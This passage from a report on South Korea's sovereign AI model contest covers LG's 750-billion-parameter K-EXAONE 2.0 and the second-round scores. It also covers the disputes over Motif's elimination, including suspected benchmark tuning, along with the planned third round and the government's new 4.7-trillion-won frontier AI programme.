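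K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, which LG says makes it the largest model developed in Korea. The table compares it with the models of the other two remaining teams.

| Team | Parameters in January | Parameters in August | Growth | August index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG | 236 billion | 750 billion | 3.2 times | 31.0 |
| SK Telecom | 519 billion | 688 billion | 1.3 times | 35.0 |
| Upstage | 102.6 billion | 250 billion | 2.4 times | 37.4 |

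Of these three models, the smallest had the best index score and the largest had the worst. This doesn't prove that size was a mistake. LG had to learn how to train a model more than three times as large in about half a year, while the state's allotment for a team had grown only from 512 B200 chips to around 768. SK Telecom had already done much of this learning in the first round.

LG also says it plans more post-training and reinforcement learning, which suggests the August version was unfinished. A critic quoted by Kim said LG had enlarged the model without doing the supervised fine-tuning properly. Both accounts could be true, because a large pre-trained model with too little post-training can perform worse than a smaller one that has had more.

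LG's explanation is plausible, but the company chose the model's size knowing when the evaluation would take place. If the larger model has more potential, it should pull ahead once LG has had time to finish training it, and the third round will be a fair test of that.

K-EXAONE led the five models on most of the tests for which the teams published scores, and the outside index also ranked it first in Korea. The second round is not a good reason to doubt that it was the best of the five in January, but January's ranking turned out to be a poor guide to which company would improve fastest. That matters because the contest's prize is the chips to train the next model.

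In August, LG did better with the human markers than on the benchmarks, coming first with the experts and the public and second with the professionals. The markers may have noticed strengths that the benchmarks missed or been influenced by LG's name, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### The disputes over Motif's elimination

Motif's high index score led some people to suspect "benchmaxxing", which means tuning a model to do well on particular public tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company replied that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, so the ministry did not hold the accusation against anyone. This finding does not rule out milder tuning.

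The NIA benchmark's questions were confidential, so it offers a partial check on tuning. Motif led the index by ten points but came last on the NIA benchmark. That could be a sign of tuning, but the NIA benchmark was also fairly easy for all four teams, which would have hidden most of a real lead. Each team earned between 85% and 89% of its points, and Motif was only 0.7 points behind the leader.

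Motif complained that people in the user trials who knew which company had made each model might favour famous names over a little-known start-up. It also asked the ministry to explain why its lead on the index had disappeared. The average marks out of five, calculated from the published totals, were as follows.

| Panel | SK Telecom | LG | Upstage | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 AI professionals | 3.86 | 3.76 | 3.59 | 2.80 |
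| 185 members of the public | 3.77 | 3.79 | 3.65 | 2.85 |

Motif's website may have answered ordinary requests worse than its scores on coding and financial tasks would suggest, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than Motif's lack of fame. Upstage is also a start-up, yet the public marked it almost as high as LG and SK Telecom. The professionals, who run AI start-ups and are more likely to have heard of Motif, rated it no more favourably than the public did. Upstage is better known than Motif, so fame may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Publishing the users' questions and some of the answers, with personal details removed, would help to settle this.

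Ryu said the organisers had screened the marks for block voting, such as users giving one company full marks or the lowest possible mark. This would catch an obvious attempt to rig the result, but not a general preference for familiar companies.

Critics of the expert panel asked how LG could come first with the experts and last on the index. One reason is that LG barely led with the experts. They gave LG 29.5 points, SK Telecom 29.3 and Upstage 29.1, and with only ten experts scoring, the 0.4-point gap between LG and Upstage could easily be chance. The panel also judged more than performance. Motif was more clearly behind with 27.1, but even if the experts had given it as many points as LG, it would still have finished last overall, with 68.2.

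The critics had a stronger case that the ministry should publish the experts' questions, the companies' answers and the technical reasons for the marks. The ministry replied that it had judged the models on expertise, usability and industrial impact as well as the index, and that Motif had received low marks overall in the first two. It did little to explain why those marks were low.

### How the scores came out

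On 18 August, the ministry published the gaps between first and fourth place, which Ryu called very slight (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*). Two days later, after criticism, it published the name and score of the leader in each category. According to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, the ministry had given the same level of detail in January.

The full release a week later made the biggest difference because it showed that LG and SK Telecom tied in the human markers' scores and that the user trials kept LG in the contest. The leaders' scores and the averages would not have shown either.

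### The third round

LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are now competing for two places. The ministry promised each about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of 2026, at a rental cost of roughly 40 billion won per team. It had planned to hold the evaluation by the end of the year, but now expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027.

The criteria were still under discussion in October. Researchers interviewed by 서 in September wanted a wider range of tests. Ahn Kwang-seob, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, argued that a good model should do well on any test, so the ministry should use several that measure different abilities. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested using outside indices as a pass mark or limiting them to 20 or 30% of the total. Lee warned that otherwise the state would be spending its budget to climb a foreign leaderboard. The 25 points for the index in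 August were already within that range.

Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, said the ministry should set specific usability targets in advance so companies could prepare and accept the result. This would have helped in August, when usability counted heavily but the teams had little to aim for beyond a user rating from 1 to 5.

During the ministry's review of the project in September, it was unclear whether there would be a third round. According to Nam, Bae had said in August that the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards", and people in the market doubted that the Korean models could compete with the latest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bae then wrote on Facebook that the third evaluation would go ahead as planned. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of the National Assembly, criticized the ministry's argument that the AI landscape had changed,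 writing that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy".

### The separate frontier programme

In October, the ministry set out a two-track plan. The existing project would continue, but the government wanted the project's models to specialise more in particular industries. A new "frontier AI" programme would try to build a model that surpassed the open models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

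Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, put the state's investment in the new programme at 4.7 trillion won, about 24 times the 193.6 billion in the first budget for the existing project. The ministry plans to spend about 3.9 trillion on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion on training data. Participating companies will have to match the state's money with private investment. According to 서 (2026) in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*, the data budget is meant to produce about a trillion tokens of high-quality text, at a cost of 0.8 won per token. LG used more than ten times as many tokens to train K-EXAONE, so the ministry must be counting on much better material than ordinary web text.

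Ryu explained the change in an interview, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026). The ministry had asked companies and experts whether an elimination contest with more chips would be enough to catch up with frontier models. They broadly agreed that the state needed to concentrate its resources instead of spreading them over several teams. Ryu said Korea could not realistically match the richest American companies but could aim to come close to the best Chinese models.

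This is a serious criticism of the original contest, which had divided a small stock of chips among competing teams for more than a year. Through the contest, several companies did learn to train large models, and the government learned which of them were good at it. But those benefits are greatest at the beginning, and the case for concentrating resources grows as the leading foreign models become more expensive to match.

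Experts were unsure that both tracks could last. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quoted Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University, who questioned whether the older project would still be necessary. He expected companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier model once one existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define the new programme's goals and avoid paying for the same data twice.

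Bae answered that industry does not always need the most powerful model, and that cost, speed, security and specialisation matter too. LG's EXAONE 4.5, a separate model that also works with images, is due to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day for the interior ministry, and a frontier model may be unnecessarily expensive for work like that. But specialised Korean models will have to compete with Chinese open-weight ones, which companies can adapt for the same purposes.

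The support that the two finalists will receive is less certain than it was. The South Korean government said in October that the project would run through its planned fourth phase, with chips for both teams. But Ryu also said that the ministry was considering whether to support them differently. The frontier programme will be open to companies that were never in the contest, and the finalists will not enter it automatically, though the ministry may give them some advantage in the selection.

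The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*, reported that the budget included 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and researchers to build a top-tier Korean model. This is probably the same sum as the 4.7 trillion announced in October, because the September proposal's 3.85 trillion for chips and 0.8 trillion for data add up to 4.65 trillion. Ko Byoung-chul, a professor at Keimyung University, said the government should also become the first customer for Korean AI services, so that start-ups could build a track record to help them win other buyers.

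The ministry had planned to invite applications for the frontier programme as soon as the budget passed. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry expects to choose the recipients around February 2027, when the third round ends, and that the programme is due to start in March.
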